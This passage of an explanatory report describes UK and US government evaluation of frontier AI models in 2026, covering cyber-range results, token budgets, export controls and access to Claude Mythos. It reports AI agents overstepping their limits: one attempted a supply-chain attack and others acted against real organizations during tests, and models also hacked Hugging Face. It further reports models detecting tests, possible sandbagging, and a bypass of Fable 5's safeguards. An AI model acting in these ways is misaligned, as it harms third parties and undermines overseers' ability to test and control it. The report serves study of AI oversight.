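where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* attempts out of ten. A standard 95 percent interval starts at the value of *p* for which three or more successes would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, which is about 7 percent. It ends at the value for which three or fewer would happen only 2.5 percent of the time, about 65 percent. A model that succeeds half the time would still manage three or fewer successes in about one set of ten out of six. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would shrink to between 21 and 40 percent.

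A company worried about being attacked may care less about the exact success rate than about whether it is above zero. An attacker who succeeds 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of getting in at least once in ten tries, and one who succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance. These figures assume that failed attempts alert nobody, which was true on The Last Ones because the range had no active defenders and the test did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once somebody had given it access to them.

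A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The rise from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself. If the two versions were equally good, their nine successes would split at least this unevenly about 37 percent of the time. But the newer version was also the first model to finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which it did in three of ten attempts.

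AISI also estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling in a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly a sixfold increase in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend.

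These estimates are rough. Experts guessed how long a person would need for almost two thirds of the tasks, and only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so the tasks were too easy to measure the limit of its ability.

### The test that was meant to last

AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, AISI had deliberately left a way in for models to find. For Zero Energy, its Cyber and Autonomous Systems team wanted to see whether a model could discover its own route into a well-secured company network, as *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains.

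Two OpenAI models solved the range the first time AISI tested them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

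The intervals below use the same method as for the three successes in ten.

| Reported | Model | Range | Successful attempts | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
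| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72–100% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74–100% |

Even at the bottom of its interval, GPT-6.2 Astra would break into this network about three times in four, so the test conditions are a bigger reason for caution than the small samples. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show what an ordinary customer could do. Zero Energy also had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. Nobody can say how much harder the test would have been without the error, but GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, so the newer models were clearly much better.

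Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." Future ranges may not hold for long either. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, it doubles once in the time AISI needs to build a range like Zero Energy. A range twice as hard as the best model can manage when work begins may be solvable by the time it is ready.

### Why cheap tests understate ability

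A model working on a long task uses tokens as it reasons, issues commands and reads the results. Most evaluations limit how many it can use. Suppose a model needs about 10 million tokens to complete an attack, while an older model gets stuck at the fifth step and never finishes. If the limit is 2.5 million, both score zero. If it is 100 million, the newer model often succeeds and the older one still scores zero. The lower limit therefore hides both the newer model's ability and its improvement over the older one.

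In July 2026 AISI reported that raising these limits changed how capable agents appeared, how difficult a task they could solve and how fast the frontier seemed to move. According to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026), the institute warned that developers and policymakers who relied on tests with lower limits could make bad decisions about risk, including about whether to release a model.

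AISI's time horizons have this weakness. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when measuring them, compared with up to 100 million on the ranges, and recent models gain the most from a higher limit. It keeps the low limit to compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, the best models complete so many of the tasks that AISI cannot calculate a horizon. The low limit is reasonable for tracking a trend, but it makes the horizons a poor guide to the most a determined attacker could get from a model.

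Running a single range twelve times, at $168 a run, still costs only about $2,000, far less than five months of work by specialists. Covering many risks costs more. A set of 200 tasks as long as Zero Energy, with ten attempts at each, would cost $336,000 for one version of one model. Testing 30 versions a year would cost about $10 million, more than a tenth of AISI's budget. The institute has released a tool that saves some of this money by stopping attempts at a task once the estimate is precise enough.

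When a model fails a task in a low-budget test, ministers should treat the result as weak evidence of safety, because someone with more money or better tools might get the model to succeed. Success in the same test is strong evidence that the model has the ability.

### Models that recognize a test

Recent models often write in their reasoning that they may be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96 percent of cases in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

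Whether a model suspects it is being tested matters less when the test measures ability. If testers tell a model to break into a network and it succeeds, it has the skill, whatever it wrote about being tested. Only a failure is ambiguous, because the model might be deliberately doing worse than it can, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging in an exercise it reported in December 2025.

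Tests of behavior are distorted more. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 percent of the cases where it writes that it may be in a test, and in 10 percent of the others. If it writes this 96 percent of the time, testers will see a violation rate of about 1.4 percent (0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 10). In ordinary use, where nothing suggests a test, the rate could be 10 percent. The testers could look only at the cases where the model doesn't mention a test, but these are 4 percent of the total, so they would need 2,500 cases to get 100 useful ones. Even then, a model may react to signs of a test without writing anything about them.

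The 96 percent figure does not prove that suspicion made the model behave better. To find that out, testers have to vary how realistic the test looks and see whether the behavior changes. But it is hard to make a test look real. In April 2026 AISI described placing an AI agent in a closed environment on its research platform and trying to hide from the agent where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

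A lab has an advantage over AISI because it has records of how its model behaves with real customers and can copy real tasks into its tests. AISI could ask for these records, but customers' privacy and commercial secrecy give companies reasons to refuse.

### An accident during AISI's own testing

In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people and organizations during one of its cyber evaluations. The institute had given the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a small number of runs they used it outside their task. It later examined why one of the agents, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which targets software that others rely on. Eight months before the disclosure, when the trends report came out, the government had said that no model in the institute's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous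 behavior.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it resumed most testing around October 1, after tightening control of internet access, adding monitoring during the tests and reviewing how it designs them. These changes were necessary, but they may make the tests less realistic. An agent without internet access cannot look up a technique or download a tool, so it may score lower than it would if a criminal were using it. The lack of access also gives the agent one more sign that it is being tested.

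OpenAI and Anthropic had similar accidents that summer, so AISI's accident does not suggest that the state is unusually careless at testing models. But a public body that runs the strongest models without safeguards needs some of the same security as a frontier lab, even if it never trains a model.

### Access by agreement

AISI is a research organization, not a regulator, so it cannot demand access to a model, order a company to delay a release or fine anyone. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading companies agreed in principle that governments could test their models before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not yet given the institute early access. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful models but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

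The institute's access to models improved without a law requiring it. In November and December 2024, the institute and its American counterpart published joint pre-deployment tests of an Anthropic model and of OpenAI's o1. In 2026 the institute was testing Anthropic's Mythos Preview while the EU's AI Office was still asking the company for access.

Companies have good reasons to cooperate. AISI's staff find jailbreaks that the labs have missed and can draw on knowledge from the intelligence agencies that no company has. In 2026 they also began looking for weaknesses in the monitors that labs use to watch their own AI agents. A favorable result from a respected government body is good publicity, and voluntary testing may help companies argue that a law is unnecessary.

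The company still decides most of the terms. It chooses which version to hand over and when, and only it can switch off a closed model's safeguards. AISI's published result for Mythos Preview in April was for an earlier version than the one it received a few weeks later. AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra for the Zero Energy test from November 10 to 13, and OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Four days is enough to run a prepared test, but not to design a new one if the results raise an unexpected question.

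AISI published the Zero Energy results on December 1, about two weeks after customers began using GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI's results supported that rating. The institute may well have told OpenAI its findings before the launch. But if it had disagreed with the release, it could only have argued with OpenAI, warned ministers or published its objections. If it had published them, it might have lost access to the next model.

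Open-weight models are an exception, because AISI can download them like anybody else. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it behind the leading closed American models on cyber tasks. That month AISI estimated that recent open-weight models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The government can use such tests to estimate how long it has before an ability it has seen in a closed model becomes available to everyone, but they come too late to influence the open-weight model's release.

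The institute also depends on people whom the labs would like to hire. In 2025 it advertised research jobs at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but far below what frontier labs pay. Some researchers accept the lower pay because AISI can offer a chance to influence policy and early access to several companies' models, which no single lab can. But two years of testing frontier models makes a researcher more valuable to the companies, and anyone who hopes to work for one later has a reason not to antagonize it.

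The institute can reduce the damage when people leave by keeping their methods in shared tools. It released Inspect, its evaluation software, as open source in 2024 and published parts of its other research software in 2026. A new employee can therefore repeat an old test fairly quickly. Designing the next test range still takes people who understand what the newest models can do, and most of them work for the companies that build those models.

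## The US government's AI testing center

The UK institute's American counterpart is a much smaller office in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. NIST had relevant experience. As the National Bureau of Standards, it had helped DARPA test speech-recognition systems in the 1980s. The Biden administration announced the office in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

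The first new name came with new priorities. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as an excuse for regulation, and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The institute had never been able to limit anyone, because its standards were voluntary. NIST (2025) described the new center as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, and Lutnick gave it more work on foreign models. The second renaming mostly changed the vocabulary. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that an executive order had told federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The new name therefore does not mean that the center tests only superhuman systems.

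The center's main job is to test commercial models for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons, using only unclassified methods. It also compares American models with foreign ones and checks the foreign ones for hidden backdoors. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* adds a duty to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The same office must therefore look for faults in American models and argue against foreign rules for them, which gives it a reason to keep bad results quiet.

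### Agreements with labs and contractors

Like the UK institute, the center depends on the labs' consent to test closed models before release. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, and the joint tests with Britain followed that winter. OpenAI learned of new weaknesses in its products from this work and later extended it to its AI agents, according to CyberScoop's summary of an OpenAI blog post. In 2026 Microsoft signed agreements with both governments' testers and announced them in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

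NIST has also agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the whole government, to help evaluate models when federal agencies buy them. This may give the center some leverage, because developers that want federal customers have a reason to accept tests even though no law requires them to.

The center also relies on companies to help write its tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds testing tools for governments and businesses, published DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models answered roughly half correctly, and the best managed 67 percent. They usually answered even when they identified that a question could have a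 dangerous use. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

DualChem, the partnership's first benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), came out 20 months after the partnership began. Scale, which would gain business from more tests, told FedScoop it could build similar ones in any field the government cares about. But Meta, whose models the center may need to test, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025.

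### How the center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro as an open-weight model, so the center could test it without permission. In April 2026 its staff ran the model on rented Nvidia chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced one of the company's results to check their setup. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), they then used nine benchmarks in cyber, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They had committed to the benchmarks in advance, so they could not pick ones on which a Chinese model did badly.

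DeepSeek could not easily have trained its model on two of the nine tests. One is PortBench, which the center wrote and kept private. It requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language. The other is a restricted set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning.

To combine the results, the center used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each model gets a rating *R* and each task a difficulty *D* on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the task is

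*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*D* − *R*)/400))

so an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. NIST gave DeepSeek V4 Pro a rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a rating of 1260. On a task with a difficulty of 800, DeepSeek's model has an even chance and GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. On an easy task with a difficulty of 300, the chances are 95 percent and more than 99 percent, so easy tests hardly separate the two.

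| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges (cyber) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 44% | 41% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | 46% | no result |
| Average of the other six | 92% | 87% | 88% | 85% |
| Overall rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. NIST rated it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Nearly all of this disagreement comes from the first three rows of the table. NIST weighted the five fields equally and tested cyber and abstract reasoning with one benchmark each, so those three rows would carry half the weight if the rating used only these nine benchmarks.

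A single rating also omits differences between benchmarks. DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Opus 4.6 on the other six, which would be unexpected if Opus 4.6 were simply the more capable model. DeepSeek may have prepared its model for well-known public tests, or the model may be better at science and mathematics than at long practical tasks. In software, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44 percent on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, had a similar drop, from 73 to 41 percent. The drop is therefore no sign that DeepSeek in particular had trained for the public test, and PortBench may just be harder for weaker models.

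The center gave each model the same token budget, which makes the comparison fair. But the UK institute found that tight budgets hide the abilities of newer models most, so the eight-month gap might change with a larger budget. The cyber score for DeepSeek V4 Pro is also partly an estimate, because the center ran only some of the challenges and used the statistical model to fill in the rest.

The center was evidently willing to publish a result that favored DeepSeek, a Chinese company. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks where it could compare costs. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* had judged earlier DeepSeek models worse than American ones on cost, performance and security.

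### From a firing to a halt in publication

The center had already lost a director when the DeepSeek evaluation came out on May 1. The government hired him in April and fired him within days, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST took over as acting director.

On June 2, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It set up a separate, classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyberattacks. The Treasury secretary and the directors of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) are in charge. A model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for up to 30 days of access before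 the model is released to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary. Thirty days would be an improvement on the four days the UK institute had with GPT-6.2 Astra.

Choosing the NSA was reasonable because it knows far more about cyberattacks than NIST does. But Mingyan Liu, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects that the NSA director both helps set the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. For example, if the NSA tested with too small a token budget, it could pass a dangerous model as an ordinary one. Liu wants the Pentagon to bring in federally funded research centers such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already do classified work and take no money from the developers, while government agencies keep the final decision.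 Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, because the order contains none.

A week after the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. On June 26, Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to two White House officials about reports that the center had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Budd (2026) accepted that the NSA should have a role, but asked the White House to let the center continue its work and publish as much as possible. He argued that the center's research helped companies and independent testers, and that it had warned American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

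There are good reasons to keep test questions secret. Developers can train their models on published questions, and a detailed cyber test might help an attacker. These are much weaker reasons for hiding the results. With PortBench, the center had kept the tasks private but published every model's score.

Despite the halt, on July 17 the center released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on another Chinese open-weight model. The center judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, and equal in cyber skills to one released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 would help a user develop cyberattacks and refused fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models. The center added that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

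The center also published its joint test of Kimi K3 with the UK institute, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), and covered GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. The Associated Press therefore overstated the change when it wrote in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. But NIST's list of the center's publications includes no new evaluation devoted to an American model after June. The public can still learn a little about American models from the comparisons with Chinese ones, mainly about their abilities and much less about their safety.

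In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. OpenAI had already urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. The government finalized a voluntary framework for testing models in August but did not release it, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests are or what part the center plays in them.

### Guidance after the summer's accidents

The center kept writing general advice. In October it responded to the summer's escapes by AI agents with ten voluntary practices, written with the NSA and CISA. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a control incident as an agent taking significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's limits. The practices include monitoring agents, shutting them down, and strengthening containment before restarting them. Companies should also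 notify the government and share information publicly, but they face no penalty if they don't.

On November 24 the center asked for comments by February 22, 2027, on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). The draft is about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do. Uplift is often a better guide to danger than a model's exam score, but measuring it is expensive. Suppose that 20 percent of beginners can complete a laboratory task without a model and 30 percent can do it with one. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group. Developers would probably release a stronger model before the researchers had recruited and tested everyone.

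### Reporting to the White House

In November two former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect people who still work there. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. It instead cited Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates AI policy, and a study of AI risks that Trump had requested from a council of science advisers.

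Critics fear political staff will soften or withhold findings that embarrass the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would be in charge. Others think an office closer to the president would have more influence and perhaps more money. In September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, and the administration has not said how it will check whether they comply. The center could do some of this if the White House wanted it to.

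The center had limited independence even before this change. It belongs to a department whose secretary the president can fire at any time, and the government had already fired one director within days. And being close to political leaders doesn't necessarily ruin a testing body. The UK institute is part of a ministry, yet it publishes results on American models and disclosed its own accident.

The informality of the arrangement is a bigger problem than the closeness. Written rules could state who may see a result before publication and who may delay it. Without such rules, if a White House official asks the center to leave something out, Congress may never learn of the request. The argument about influence is easier to test, since greater influence should lead to a larger budget and more published work, and the center had neither by early November.

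### What a larger center would cost

Congress gave the center $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Associated Press puts this at about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. That slightly understates the center's funding, because it also received a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. With the loan, it had about $15 million for 2026, according to the think tank IFP, or roughly a sixth of the UK institute's budget.

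IFP estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. The last column below shows how many the center could employ if it spent its whole budget on them and bought no computing power.

| Funding level | Dollars a year | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Regular funding, 2024–2026 | 10 million | 28 |
| Obernolte's bill | 20 million | 57 |
| White House request for 2027 | 27 million | 77 |
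| IFP's estimate of full need | 84 million | 240 |
| Obernolte's own estimate of need | about 100 million | 285 |

The White House request would pay for little more than what IFP calls a limited center, which could run basic tests but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. Officials also prepared the request before Mythos came out. The British institute's budget is a better guide to what the United States should spend than its share of total British government spending, because testing a model costs about the same whatever the size of the country. IFP's $84 million is close to that budget. Matching the British share would take $850 million a year, IFP calculates.

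Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, has sponsored a bipartisan bill, H.R. 9363, to establish the center in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, with $20 million a year for the center. Obernolte had proposed raising that amount to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know the exact need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the increase.

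At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, Obernolte asked Michael Kratsios about the center's resources. Kratsios, who had signed the cover letter of the 2019 research plan, now directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. He agreed that the center could "certainly benefit from more resources" and said it needed to recruit talented people for temporary "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Temporary posts would help with hiring, since a researcher who wouldn't give up a lab's salary for a whole career might do so for two years. However, staff would regularly return to the companies they had been testing.

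Other proposals would get around the limits of the civil service. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists suggests adding to the center's capacity with a new federally funded laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department. Such laboratories can usually pay more than a government agency. IFP supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects with NIST. The foundation would bring in money faster than the usual budget process, but some of it could come from companies whose models the center tests.

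A commerce secretary can now rename or reorganize the center at will, as Lutnick did in 2025. Obernolte's bill would make the center harder to abolish by establishing it in law, but Congress would still have to appropriate its money each year. At the time of the July hearing, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced.

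## Who was allowed to test Claude Mythos in 2026

The Commerce Department's testing center was one of the few government offices that could try Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic had decided not to release the model to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Public bodies in the United States and Europe wanted to examine it for the same reason, but Anthropic chose who could use it, and from June the US government also had a say in that decision.

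| Date in 2026 | Decision | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 7 | About 50 organizations get Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Its own choice of partners |
| By April 13 | Britain's AISI tests Mythos Preview | Anthropic and AISI | Voluntary cooperation |
| June 2 | About 150 more organizations may join | Anthropic, after talks with the US government | Its own choice, with security conditions |
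| June 12 | Foreign nationals may not use Mythos 5 or Fable 5 without a license | US Commerce Department | Export control law |
| June 12 | Nobody may use either model | Anthropic | Compliance with the order |
| June 26 | Some US organizations get Mythos 5 back | US Commerce Department | Approval while the order was in force |
| June 30 | The license requirement ends | US Commerce Department | Withdrawal of the order |
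| September 1 | Mythos 5.1 goes only to US organizations | Anthropic, in coordination with the US government | No published order |
| By September 10 | The EU's ENISA tests Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Talks with the European Commission |
| By November | AISI tests Mythos 5.2 before release | Anthropic and AISI | Voluntary cooperation |

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic distributed Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a program meant to let the organizations behind widely used software fix its flaws before attackers had similar tools. It named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organizations got the model, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. No law required the company to share the model or specified who should get it.

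Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported on June 2 that the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The company was adding about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The Free Press Journal reported that the countries included India, Japan, France and Germany, and 9to5Mac, citing the Financial Times, reported that NATO and Samsung had joined.

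Anthropic looked for partners whose software would cause a catastrophe if attacked successfully. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to get flaws fixed quickly, but it favors organizations that maintain software. A national cybersecurity agency advises thousands of organizations but may maintain hardly any of the software they run. By Anthropic's standard, such an agency had a weaker claim to access than a maker of network equipment, even though the agency's government needed to know how dangerous the model was. Anthropic did list "safety testers" among its priorities for later expansions.

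### The agencies left waiting

Britain had no such trouble getting access. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in April that AISI had already tested Mythos Preview, and AISI published its results six days after Anthropic's announcement. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* credits this access to AISI's technical staff and its good relations with the companies. AISI had tested at least 16 models by then.

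CISA is the US agency that helps banks, power plants and other essential services defend against cyberattacks. According to Axios' *Scoop*, it did not have Mythos Preview in April, though Anthropic had briefed it on what the model could do. At least one bank, JPMorganChase, did have the model. The NSA was also using it, even though the Pentagon, which oversees the NSA, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

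Neither Anthropic nor CISA explained why CISA was left out. The Trump administration had been shrinking CISA, which had lost more than a third of its staff, and Axios could not determine whether the turmoil had slowed the agency's request for access. The White House's national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials negotiating wider access for civilian agencies, so the decision may not have been Anthropic's alone.

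CISA got full access around the second week of June, two months after the launch, according to Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*. Even then, the cyber director's office had not clearly told CISA how it should use the model.

Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, talked with Anthropic about Mythos but did not get to test it. Politico asked officials at eight national agencies in Europe about the model, and only the BSI confirmed it was in talks with the company. Its head, Claudia Plattner, said the talks had given the agency useful insight into how Mythos worked. The BSI could not tell from these talks whether Anthropic was overstating or understating what the model could do. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not say whether it was in contact with Anthropic.

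Laura Caroli, who helped draft the EU's AI Act, blamed the EU's position on the law's focus on products. She argued that Anthropic did not yet have binding duties for Mythos Preview because it had not put the model on the European market. The Decoder points out that under EU guidelines, even internal use of a model can count as putting it on the market, for example if the company needs the model to provide a service in the EU. Under either reading, the EU could not enforce these rules before August.

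Members of the European Parliament held a hearing on Mythos on May 6. Anthropic did not attend, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). Lucilla Sioli, director of the EU's AI Office, told the members that her office had talked to Anthropic but had not obtained the model.

Some officials at the hearing thought the lack of access mattered less than the headlines suggested. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said companies were already using weaker models to find and fix their own flaws. Despina Spanou of the Commission wanted governments to get the basics right, since six of the 27 member states had not yet written the EU's main cybersecurity directive into national law. They had a point, because a European hospital benefits when Microsoft repairs a flaw, no matter who found it. But an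 agency without the model must still rely on others' estimates of how much time its country has to prepare.

ENISA's prospects seemed to improve at the end of May. Anthropic told the Commission that the agency could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU body with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

### The order of June 12

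On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available to organizations that already had Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Anthropic would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter signed by Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a license before sending either model out of the United States, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign national on American soil, as Cyber Security News reported in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A release to a foreign national inside the country is called a "deemed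 export" because the law treats it as an export to the person's home country. The order covered British and German officials as well as Chinese ones, and it also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Violating it could bring criminal penalties.

The order left Americans free to use both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The same day, Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it was shutting off both models for all customers.

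The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic later learned that the government had seen a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write equivalent code. If so, the order did little to keep that ability from attackers. But Anthropic was defending its own product, and the government may have been worried about more than this report.

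A senior official told FOX Business that Anthropic had responded recklessly when problems came to light (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anonymous sources also cited a fear that a China-linked group could use the bypass to reach Mythos's abilities, but TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this motive as unconfirmed. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

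Anthropic said that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order failed to meet that standard.

The letter named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5, so some organizations kept using the older Mythos Preview. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that these organizations included the American companies Dragos and Cisco, while ENISA lost the access Anthropic had promised it less than three weeks earlier.

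### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government usually controls exports by publishing lists of restricted goods. A Biden administration rule would have put the parameters of advanced models on such a list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Lutnick's department therefore used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice to a single company that it now needs a license.

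Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the department had the authority. One of the two provisions the letter cited concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. The other, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, fits better, but only if Anthropic was exporting something.

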